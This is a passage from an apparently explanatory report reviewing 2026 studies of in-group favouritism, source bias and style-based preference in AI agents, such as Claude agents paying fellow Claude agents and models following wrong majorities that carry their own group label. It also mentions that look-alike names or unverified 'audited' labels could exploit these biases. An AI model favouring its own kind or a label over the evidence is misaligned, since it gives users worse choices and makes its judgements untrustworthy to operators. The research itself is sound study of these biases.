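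Identity therefore affects judgements, but it doesn't lead every model to favour its own family. Qwen put its family last in the code review. It may have misidentified itself, as models often do when no prompt names them. That explanation doesn't apply to Cassel and colleagues' purchasing test, where each agent's instructions included its own model name. GPT-5.5 never paid another GPT-5.5, and Grok never paid another Grok, although Grok paid agents on other models in about 24% of sessions. In *Value Leakage*, Claude models leaned towards Anthropic when they discussed investments and job offers. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

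An agent could also reasonably favour its own model because a copy may make the same choice it does. Suppose two agents each choose to cooperate or cheat. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. An agent that expects a stranger's choice to be unrelated to its own always earns more by cheating. But if it expects a copy of itself to make the same choice with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* points on average and cheating earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The argument works only if the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, an approach some decision theorists reject.

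*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models how similar another agent was to them could make them cooperate, though models differed greatly. Some of Claude's reasoning in the purchasing test fits this account. In a repeat of the test with 40 pairs of Claude agents, Claude gave the shared identity as a reason to pay in its reasoning summaries from 10 sessions, saying that copies of the same model weren't really competing or that the request could be trusted.

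But the guess doesn't seem careful. Kundu and colleagues found that changing the set of questions behind the similarity score made little or no difference, though agreement on questions unrelated to cooperation should be weaker evidence of whether the other agent will cooperate. The models also tended to judge another model highly similar to themselves after reading its reasoning, so they may overestimate *p*. In Cassel and colleagues' test, the other agent had no money and could return nothing, so Claude could neither be cheated nor benefit from a copy's cooperation.

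Similarity is an even weaker reason to trust a model's work. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author may overlook the mistakes the author tends to make. Code from the reviewer's own family could therefore deserve more testing, even if that family writes good code on average. This would make Qwen's harsh treatment of its own family sensible, although nothing in the experiment indicates that this was Qwen's reason.

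## Do meaningless group labels also change whom agents trust?

A provider's name may carry information about its models, so an agent may prefer one name because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the work will be better. Psychologists can rule out this kind of explanation by sorting people into groups on trivial grounds. In 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues did this using criteria such as which abstract painter people preferred. Participants then divided rewards between other people, knowing little about them except their groups. They tended to favour their own group, even though they had nothing to gain from these decisions.

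A minimal-group experiment assigns people or agents to groups with meaningless labels. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each translator is "blue" or "green". The two groups then have the same average quality and the same spread, so if a blue purchasing agent still prefers blue translators, accurate base rates can't explain the preference. The agent may simply prefer its own group, hold a mistaken belief about it, or expect members of a group to treat each other better.

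### Sharing points

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran the experiment on 64 gpt-4o-mini agents. Each agent played a school pupil in one of two random groups and chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two other pupils. In one version, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, and lower-numbered options gave more to the first recipient and less to the second. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose option 6.9 on average, which is almost an even split. When the first recipient came from the agent's own group and the second from the other, the average fell to 4.2, close to option 4, which gives 15 points to the recipient from the agent's own group and 9 to the other.

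The agents also favoured their own group in a version where the other group lost more than theirs gained. The favouritism disappeared when the experimenters told them the other group was human. It came back when false notes in an agent's profile or memory suggested that no real humans were involved, so the restraint depended on whether the agent believed the other group was human.

Like paying for another agent's supplies, dividing points measures generosity rather than trust.

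### Accepting an answer

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) came closer to measuring trust by testing whose answers a model accepts. The study used 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and nine tasks that ranged from comparing line lengths to science questions and logic puzzles. A model first answered each question alone. If it was right, it got the same question again in a new session, along with answers from seven scripted peers, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons.

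The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases without group labels, 16.7% when the peers had the model's own label, and 7.6% when they had the other label. In a similar experiment with people in 1990, the corresponding figures were 32%, 58% and 8%. The labels changed the models' answers in the same directions as people's, but sharing a label had a much smaller effect on the models.

There were three kinds of labels. Some models were told that they were in Group Blue and that their peers were in Blue or Green. Some were told that their peers were either from their own model family or GPT models, and some that their peers were either AI assistants or humans. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, first when they had to answer immediately and then when they had to explain their reasoning before answering.

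| What separated the groups | Own group, immediate answer | Other group, immediate answer | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colour | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

In immediate answers, the meaningless colours produced the widest gap, at 12 percentage points, and swapping blue and green made almost no difference. Model family produced a gap of 9 points. A small Llama model that judged its peers by competence would have little reason to trust GPT models less than other Llamas, so this gap also looks more like a reaction to group membership than an estimate of quality. The models didn't clearly discount human majorities. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught them to respect human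 input, or that they already assumed unlabelled participants in a study were human.

Because the peers were always wrong, a model that distrusted the other group did better here. The same distrust would be harmful when the other group is right, a case that *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Each agent played a character, such as a software engineer, and heard from one peer with a similar character and one with a different one, so the groups weren't arbitrary.

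In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the agents accepted a wrong answer more often from a similar character than from a different one, by 2 to 12 percentage points. The difference could be much larger when only one side gave correct answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o correctly answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test.

| Which peer was right | Peers about equally similar to the agent | One peer almost identical, the other unrelated |
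|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.5% | 52.8% |
| The less similar one | 71.9% | 58.0% |
| The more similar one | 72.9% | 87.0% |

A correct answer from an unrelated character improved GPT-4o's accuracy by only 5 points, while one from a near-twin improved it by 34. Character descriptions carry some information, since a data scientist may know more statistics than an artist, but the agents' own characters varied widely, so any preference for particular occupations should largely have cancelled out. Hiding the peers' characters nearly eliminated the bias. Across 57 school and university subjects, the bias was larger in those GPT-4o found harder. An agent that can't judge the Korean translation itself may therefore be most influenced by who recommends it.

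### When a correct voice backfires

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often repeated an obviously wrong answer after everybody else in the room had given it. When one other person gave the right answer, the share of these wrong answers fell from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues tested their models in the same way, by having one of the seven peers give the right answer.

A correct peer with the same label as the majority made hardly any difference. But when the majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct peer to the other, the model adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when all seven peers agreed on it, even though six votes against one are weaker evidence than seven against none. The model may have treated the other group's support for an answer as a reason to reject it. Or the presence of a single peer from the other group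 may have made it pay more attention to the labels. In a system with agents from several vendors, one agent's correct objection could therefore make another agent more likely to accept the wrong answer.

Soffer and colleagues also tested labels that claim something about quality, describing peers as "safety-audited", "unaudited" or similar, without proof. When the model's own status was unspecified, it followed a wrong majority with such a credential in 19.6% of cases and one without it in 6.2%. Models told that they lacked the credential still followed peers with it more often (18.9%) than peers who also lacked it (11.8%), so an unverified claim of quality outweighed a shared label. A translator could exploit this by writing "audited" on its card.

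### How far reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering removed most of the label effect. The average gap between majorities from the model's own group and those from the other group shrank from 9.1 to 2.4 percentage points, and correct outsiders no longer backfired on average. Soffer and colleagues describe the bias as largely neutralised, but the remaining gap was too large to be chance. Part of the reduction came from the models becoming more independent in general, since with reasoning they followed an unlabelled majority only 6.7% of the time. A majority from the model's own group still misled it 1.4 times as often as one from the other group when it reasoned, compared with 2.2 times as often when it answered at once.

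Lei and colleagues did not let their agents show any reasoning, which may have made the bias look larger than it would be in ordinary use. They also tested three remedies on GPT-4o. A short instruction to judge answers only by their correctness worked better than two longer procedures, one in which the model argued both sides and another in which it consulted imaginary advisers.

An operator can't count on an agent reasoning through every decision, because reasoning costs money and takes time. A purchasing agent might reason carefully about a contract but use a small, fast model to sort 200 catalogue entries into a shortlist, and a label could have its full effect on that shortlist.

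### Putting a price on favouritism

In all these experiments, an agent could favour its group without giving anything up. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, also tested what happens when favouring the group requires a sacrifice, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents formed two groups of four with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In one version of the task, an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept none. In the second version, it could also keep points for itself.

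Chen measured favouritism as the points for the agent's own group minus the points for the other group, compared with the same choice without labels. Among the 12 OpenAI models with a clear label effect, median favouritism was about 6 points in the free version and about 2 in the costly version. Favouritism fell from 9.2 to 4.4 for gpt-5.4 and from 9.6 to 2.3 for gpt-5.6-terra.

Some of this fall occurs because the agents gave away fewer points. Without any shared history, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten. Even a strong preference can then produce a low measure of favouritism. An agent that keeps six points, gives three to its own group and gives one to the other shows favouritism of only 2, even though its own group gets three times as much.

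The wording of the task also mattered. Chen took the version in which agents couldn't keep any points and changed it one phrase at a time. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of agents that gave all ten points to one side from more than half to a quarter, although the agents still couldn't keep any. The original wording apparently encouraged agents to treat the label as the point of the exercise. Chen found that no earlier minimal-group study of language models made the decider give up anything of its own, and the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment also read that they would receive no points in the current round.

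Choosing a translator is more like the costly version, because the importer loses something by choosing badly. The models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment lost nothing by adopting a wrong answer, so it is unclear whether the label would also influence answers less if mistakes carried a penalty.

### What the agents had seen

The groups in Chen's experiment took on meaning as the agents played. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of what it gave and received. The agents then made a single decision in the costly version.

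This history mattered more than the label alone. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, it added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, and some models reached their maximum after two rounds. The effect also carried over to strangers who had just joined with a Blue or Gold label and had never interacted with anyone. With gpt-4.1-mini, history added 3.8 points of favouritism between familiar agents and 3.5 between strangers. Similarly, an agent that had good experiences with several blue translators might prefer an unknown blue one to an unknown green one.

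To find out how the history influenced the agents, Chen replaced the real rounds with scripted ones. In one script, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. A fourth script kept the groups' favouritism but changed two individuals, so that the candidate from the agent's own group had always given it 0 to 2 points out of ten and the candidate from the other group had always given it 8 to 10. The table shows the resulting favouritism. Negative numbers mean that the agent gave more to the other group.

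| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Individuals contradict their groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

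All 15 OpenAI models reversed their preference when the history showed their group favouring outsiders. A fixed loyalty to one's own group would not have reversed, and it would have persisted after an even-handed history. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed.

Repayment could explain some of the same choices, because a group that favours itself also gives the agent more points, but it can't explain all of them. When the log contained only the agent's own past gifts, so that there was nothing to repay, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured their group by 4.5 to 8.2 points. These models continued the pattern in their own record. GPT-6 Astra favoured its group by only 0.2 points in that condition, but by 5.0 points when the log contained only what others had done, so repayment remains a possible motive for it.

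The last column matters most for trust. When an individual's record contradicted the group, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models followed the record, and the four smallest followed the group. The log still showed each agent's group, but Chen had removed the labels from the candidates in the final choice. When the labels were visible there, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o went back to giving slightly more to the stingy member of their own group. A label next to a record can therefore reduce the record's influence.

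The agents didn't hold one member's misconduct against the rest of its group either. When a member of the agent's own group was caught cheating, 14 of the 15 models gave that member nothing, but favouritism towards the group's other members changed by less than a point in also 14 of the 15. The agents seem to need a repeated pattern before they treat a group differently. This is a sensible way to use evidence, although the pattern may show only how the groups treat each other, not how good their work is.

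The results also depended on wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of history on gpt-4.1-mini from 3.8 points to −0.1. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for the nine OpenAI models that showed the effect with every wording.

### Identity, imitation or artefact?

A model might also favour its group because it recognises a famous experiment and reproduces the textbook result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for this effect of recognition with Asch's line task. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt described an ordinary group task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model followed the majority in 83.3% of cases, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never followed the majority under either description.

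These results make it risky to treat any single conformity rate as a stable trait. Llama 3.1 8B never followed the majority in Bose's unnamed version, but it did in more than 32% of cases on Soffer and colleagues' line task. That task drew the lines as rows of equals signs, which may be hard for small models to compare. In Bose's point-sharing task with arbitrary groups, gpt-oss-120B refused so often that the refusals became the main result. If a model refuses more often in some conditions than in others, its remaining answers can misrepresent its preferences.

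But recognition doesn't explain all the results. If Chen's agents had been repeating Tajfel's result, they would have favoured their own group whatever they had seen, and they didn't. Soffer and colleagues' models became more likely to err when the one peer who gave the right answer was an outsider, whereas repeating Asch's result would have made them more independent.

Chen's results fit poorly with social identity in the sense of a lasting attachment to one's group. In some scripted continuations, agents joined a different group and then chose between two strangers. Fourteen of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the stranger with the new group's label. Three of these models still said in about 80 to 90% of cases that they preferred their old group, so their stated loyalty didn't determine whom they rewarded.

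But copying observed behaviour can't fully explain the effect, because the models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment had no history to copy. They may have learned from human writing that people believe insiders and doubt outsiders, and followed that pattern when a prompt mentioned two groups. The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Without other information, models respond to a label with a habit learned from their training text, though less so when they reason and probably when favouritism puts them at a disadvantage. Once agents have a history, they follow what they have seen and use the label to decide which strangers to apply it to.

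The bare label hardly affected how the newest models in these experiments shared points. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided their points evenly in both versions of Chen's task, and after ten real rounds. None of them took part in Soffer and colleagues' test, so the evidence doesn't cover whether labels affect which answers they accept. It also doesn't show that these models would ignore a meaningful name. The older Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, favoured the Claude name even when that left it worse off.

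Even splits after real rounds are also weak evidence that a model would stay even-handed if others showed favouritism. Astra gave equal shares in 590 of 592 replies, but it had opened every game with an even split, so it then had only even-handed behaviour to respond to. When the scripted history showed each group favouring itself, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points, and Sonnet 5.5 did much the same. Opus 5.5 was the only model that largely avoided copying favouritism towards its own group, though it still copied generosity towards the other.

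In an open ecosystem, agents from other owners help shape whom an agent trusts. Suppose two directories label their translators "Blue" and "Gold", and the agents in each mostly hire from their own. A purchasing agent on Astra with no initial preference could begin to prefer blue translators too after reading enough of these dealings. A gold translator with a good record could still win its trust, but a gold newcomer has no record to show.

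## Does the source of an item or a judgement outweigh its content?

The directory that lists a translator is part of its provenance, and provenance is one of the first things an agent sees about almost anything it finds online. Most experiments on how agents use provenance concern hotels, products, news stories and research papers, while others concern forecasts from human and machine advisers. An agent that picks a hotel listing relies on its accuracy but doesn't give the website a task or any confidential data. Experiments on such items can therefore show whether a familiar name outweighs evidence about an individual item, but not whether an agent would delegate work to a stranger listed on a familiar site. The experiments with advisers come closer to testing trust, because the agent has to stake something on another party's judgement.

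### Identical content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 small or older models on pairs of items that differed in source but not in substance. The models chose between two accounts of the same news event, two paraphrases of the same research abstract, or two identical products. Each source appeared against every other source in its set equally often, so each would win about half of its comparisons if source names had no effect.

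The larger models in the group had clear preferences and ranked the sources in similar orders, while the smallest had weak preferences. A model's direct comparisons of sources didn't always match its choices between items from those sources. Ministral 8B's answers came close to a strict ranking when it compared 70 shopping sites by name alone, but when it chose between identical products from those sites, every site won about half the time.

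The preferences also varied with the subject. Papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of their comparisons when they were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is a sensible use of a proxy, since a journal's name gives information about who reviewed a paper that the abstract doesn't. But there were exceptions. For papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

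Khan and colleagues then had models choose among three real news articles, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, for each of 3,855 events. Showing the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose, and swapping the names changed the choices again. Models chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Telling the models to ignore preconceptions about news sources and judge only the article's quality had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for certain sources.

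Telling a model what to look for worked better. In another test, models chose among Amazon sellers, most of them little known, using prices, ratings and delivery times. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when instructed to prioritise price. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't prove that a positive instruction always works better than a prohibition.

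Khan and colleagues found that many models treated an outlet's name, web address and social media handle alike if they looked similar. When they looked different, the preference for the outlet could weaken. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under the handle @apfactcheck. They infer that an impostor could exploit this with a look-alike name, although they didn't test such an attack. A translation firm might, for instance, choose a name one letter away from a famous company's.

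In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested models with invented sources and found that a model's preference for the more credible source could reverse if the less credible source's claim appeared more than once.

### When agents do their own searching

In an ordinary search, each website offers different items, so an agent may choose a site's results because its items are better. Song, Park and colleagues (*Source Preference in the Wild*, 2026) tried to separate the effect of the site from that of the item. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. For each request, the agent wrote a search query, received up to ten live web results and chose which ones to show the user. It saw only a title, a short extract and a web address for each result, and couldn't open the pages.

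A separate language model checked which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing addresses or site names. It agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The researchers paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. They repeated each choice with the list rotated, so that every result appeared once in every position. They then compared the two results in each pair at the same position.

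A simple average of these comparisons would overrate a source that was mostly compared with weak rivals. The researchers therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which, like chess ratings, rates each source so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. From each rating they calculated a preference score, which is how many percentage points more often an agent would select an item from that source than an equally suitable one from an average source. They classed a source as preferred if its score was clearly above zero, avoided if it was clearly below, and neutral otherwise.

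Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains. A clear preference or aversion appeared in 110 of the 144 combinations of model and source, counting the four most common sources in each domain. The median scores were +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. Models could treat similar sites differently. All 12 preferred Walmart but only two preferred Target, and ten preferred Booking.com while half avoided Expedia.

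The models also largely agreed with each other. For 10 of these 12 sources, no model preferred the source while another avoided it. In the code-review experiment, by contrast, reviewers' rankings of model providers were unrelated to one another.

Song and colleagues next looked at pairs in which one item met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted the comparisons in which the agent selected only one of the two. The table shows how often it selected the worse item, as a median across models and domains.

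| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Agent selected the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The first figure ranged from 48% to 97%. Coming from an avoided source generally hurt an item more than coming from a preferred source helped it. When shopping, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the worse item 30% of the time if that item came from a preferred source and the better one from a neutral source. It chose the worse item 78% of the time if that item came from a neutral source and the better one from an avoided source.

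Selecting the item that meets fewer requirements can be the right choice. Suppose an item that misses one requirement is worth 80% as much to the user as a complete one, and the preferred site's listings are accurate 95% of the time. The incomplete item is then worth 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, on average. If the other site's listings are accurate 60% of the time, the complete item is worth only 60% on average and the agent chose well, but if they are accurate 85% of the time, it chose badly. Song and colleagues didn't measure how often each site delivers what it describes, so we can't tell from the 68% figure how many users would have been worse off.

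The figure also includes more than the effect of the name. A hotel's Facebook page and a booking page may both mention parking, but the booking page makes it easier to reserve a room. If agents choose booking pages for that reason, the booking site will count as a preferred source, and its items will also win more of these uneven comparisons.

### How much the name itself contributes

To isolate the effect of a source's name, Song and colleagues removed the web addresses from the same search results and replaced the sites' names in the text with "the website", then restored both. Across the 11 models they tested, restoring them raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9, widening the gap by almost 12 points. In nine of the models, the address alone produced more than 80% of the change.

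In a second experiment, an agent had to choose between two items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred source and one from an avoided source. The researchers presented each pair with the true sources and with the sources swapped, in both orders. If the source had no effect, the agent would choose the item labelled with the preferred source 50% of the time.

| Domain | Lowest share for the preferred name | Median model | Highest share |
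|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 60% | 70% | 82% |
| Hotels | 51% | 56% | 62% |
| Research papers | 54% | 57% | 61% |

The preferred name helped in all 36 combinations of model and domain, although three of the hotel results could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the name itself affects the choice. But a name can more easily decide the outcome when a model must choose between two equally suitable items than when it chooses from a long list of unequal ones.

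Song and colleagues also cite research by Blankenstein and colleagues in which agents favoured some tool providers over others when the tools did the same job. Choosing a tool is closer to choosing a translator, because the agent relies on the tool to do part of its work.

### A shortcut learned in training

Khan and colleagues ran a simple test of whether models prefer the sources that their training text praises. They counted how often each news outlet appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text, and the counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Two models built on the same base model but trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences, so later training can also affect which sources a model prefers.

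A preference for a source may also begin with a real difference in quality. Among the 20 most common sources in each domain, Song and colleagues found that those whose items met more requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores. The correlations were 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for research papers. A model that often saw good items from one source during training could have learned to choose that source instead of checking the item.

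To test whether training can have this effect, Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products. In each pair, one product met exactly one more requirement than the other, and training made the models more likely to choose it. The products carried invented source names, such as Kelto and Varnis, and the researchers varied how often one of the names, the target, belonged to the better product. They repeated the experiment with Amazon as the target and eBay, Etsy or AliExpress as the rival. After training, the models chose between products that met the same requirements.

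| Training | Chose the invented target source | Chose Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| Target had the better product in 50% of pairs | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| Target had the better product in 80% of pairs | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Target had the better product in 20% of pairs | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The models learned to use the name even though the correct answer in training never depended on it. Balanced training nearly removed their existing preference for Amazon, and the preference reversed when Amazon usually had the worse product in training.

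Statistical discrimination would produce a similar pattern, because an agent that judges products imperfectly should use the name to decide close cases. The trained models' implied belief about the target source was right during training but wrong in the test, where the products were equally suitable and the models had no chance to find this out. In Bohren and colleagues' terms, that would be inaccurate statistical discrimination. But this kind of training acts directly on choices, so it could also create a habit of picking a name without any belief about quality.

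A developer might train a purchasing agent on records of past translation jobs. If translation agents built on one provider's models did better in most of those jobs, the purchasing agent could learn to choose that provider even when another translation agent's sample was just as good.

### Filling in what the listing leaves out

Song and colleagues' other explanation is missing information. Some requests set a maximum price, but the search results didn't show prices. In one such case, an agent looking for children's clothes under $50 chose Walmart over eBay because it expected Walmart's price to be low enough.

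The researchers then tried three changes on pairs of products that met the same requirements. They added the same acceptable price to both listings, told the agent that the web address had nothing to do with price, or told it that the avoided retailer was usually cheap. The table shows how often five models chose the product from the preferred retailer.

| Model | Price missing | Same price added | Told address is unrelated to price | Told avoided retailer is usually cheap |
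|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

As the theory predicts, all five models relied less on the retailer's name when they saw the price. They also responded to a claim about the usual prices at the retailer they avoided, as an agent that acts on beliefs about groups would.

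Beliefs about price can't fully explain the preference, though. If they were the only cause, an identical price would have removed it, and the claim that the avoided retailer was cheap should have reversed it. Neither happened in any model. The agents may have had other beliefs about what the listings left out, such as delivery or returns, or they may have favoured the name regardless of the evidence. Other differences between the products may also explain part of the remaining gap.

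The purchasing agent faces the same problem, because neither translator's card shows an error rate for liability clauses. Test results for both translators might reduce the provider's influence on the agent's choice without removing it.

### Human and machine advisers

People also often care whether a judgement comes from a person or a machine. Many avoid an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a human expert's, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested whether language models do the same.

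In a mid-2024 study, eight models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. On a scale from 1 to 100, the models rated the humans 5 to 31 points higher than the algorithms on average. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" widened the gap, and calling it an expert algorithm narrowed it.

The models then had to bet an imaginary $100 on one of the two advisers. They saw ten past predictions by each, and the actual outcomes, for tasks such as diagnosing heart disease or predicting students' results. One adviser was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better adviser in half of the trials. Despite their stated trust in humans, the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and did so about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' results or whether offenders would commit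 another crime. When both advisers were algorithms, the models had no consistent preference.

Statistical discrimination can hardly justify betting on the adviser with the worse record. Suppose the human was right nine times out of ten and the algorithm five times out of ten. If one of them is 90% accurate and the other 50%, these records are 9⁴, or 6,561, times as likely when the human is the better adviser. To bet on the algorithm, an agent would need prior odds of more than 6,561 to 1 in its favour. The models didn't know these two accuracy levels, but a failure to compare the records properly is more plausible than such an extreme prior belief.

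An earlier experiment also found a bias against human advice, but a much smaller one. In *Human aversion?* (2025), Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha had a GPT-4 agent combine two numerical forecasts into one over hundreds of rounds. After each round, the agent learned the right answer and each forecaster's error. They measured the weight of each forecast by how close the agent's final answer came to it. Labelling a forecaster as human reduced the forecast's weight by about 1.2 to 2.5 points out of 100, compared with no label. If one forecast is 100 and the other is 120, a 1.5-point drop in one forecast's weight moves the final answer by only 0.3.

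Feng and colleagues also conclude that the agent punished human errors more severely than machine errors, but their figures don't support this. When both forecasters had high error rates, each extra unit of error reduced the weight given to a human by about 0.29 points and to a machine by about 0.30. Their other finding is better supported. In the same condition, the human label lowered the weight but had no clear effect on the trust the agent reported.

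Newer models do far better at the bets. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated their experiments with six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The average gap in stated trust had disappeared in five, and GPT-5 slightly favoured the algorithm. The table shows the chance of betting on the better adviser in a typical task, calculated from the paper's regressions. "Smaller" and "larger" refer to the two models from each family.

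| Better adviser | Smaller models, 2024 | Larger models, 2024 | Smaller models, 2026 | Larger models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 78% | 97% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Human | 31% | 68% | 93% | 96% |

The remaining advantage for algorithms in the 2026 results is small and could be due to chance. These models can therefore disregard a label when the individual record is clear. But the experiment gave them ten checked predictions from each adviser on the same kind of case, which is much more information than the purchasing agent has about either translator.

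## Can agents recognise a model by its style, and do they favour it?

An auditor can remove the provider's name from a translator's card, but the remaining text still has a style. A's description reads smoothly, and B's is three clumsy lines. Style could be a coarse proxy for the provider if different companies' models write differently, and if other models can tell them apart and treat them differently as a result. A model might also prefer one kind of prose without recognising the writer, and B could lose the job that way too.

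### Naming the company behind a text

Models differ in style, and some can now detect the differences very well. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models then read one text at a time and tried to name the model that wrote it, without a list to choose from. The table shows how often they were right.

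| Reader | Company, for texts by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Company, for texts by the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The readers cited much the same habits to explain their answers. They said that GPT hedges its claims and often uses aphorisms, Claude treats opposing views charitably and ends quietly, and Gemini uses many adjectives and clichés.

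A year earlier, *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models rarely claimed any text as their own and, when they had to name the exact model that wrote a text, did about as well as chance (10%). Newer models still rarely name the exact model, which helps reconcile the two results. Opus 5.5 didn't do so for any text by the 24 models released in 2026. A purchasing agent can therefore learn the provider from style at best, and one provider's models can behave very differently from each other, as Google's cheating rates showed.

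It may not learn even that from a card, because a card's few lines contain much less evidence than the whole stories and articles Desai and colleagues used. When Fable 5.2 tried to name the person who wrote a story, it succeeded with 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

### Choosing the better-sounding offer

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether style affects choices when no names are visible. GPT-4 reduced 109 human-written product advertisements to lists of facts, and five models wrote new descriptions from the lists. The same models then chose between two offers of each product, one with the human description and one with a model's. Similar tests used the abstracts of 100 research papers and the plot summaries of 250 films. Thirteen research assistants made some of the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows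 how often models and people chose the item with the model-written text.

| Item | Writer | Models' choices | People's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The human comparison matters because models may write better descriptions than people do, in which case people should choose them about as often as models do. People clearly chose the model-written product descriptions less often than models did, but they also liked GPT-4's abstracts, so part of the models' preference for those abstracts may be a response to quality. The human figures are rough because only six people judged each kind of item, and they could say they had no preference, which may have lowered their percentages.

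Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model's tendency to pick the first option couldn't favour either writer. But this tendency still pulls the results towards 50%, and it can be strong. Llama 3.1 picked the first option for 73% of products. A model that decides 80% of pairs by position, and prefers model-written text in 90% of the rest, would choose that text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%). So the true preference may be stronger than the table shows.

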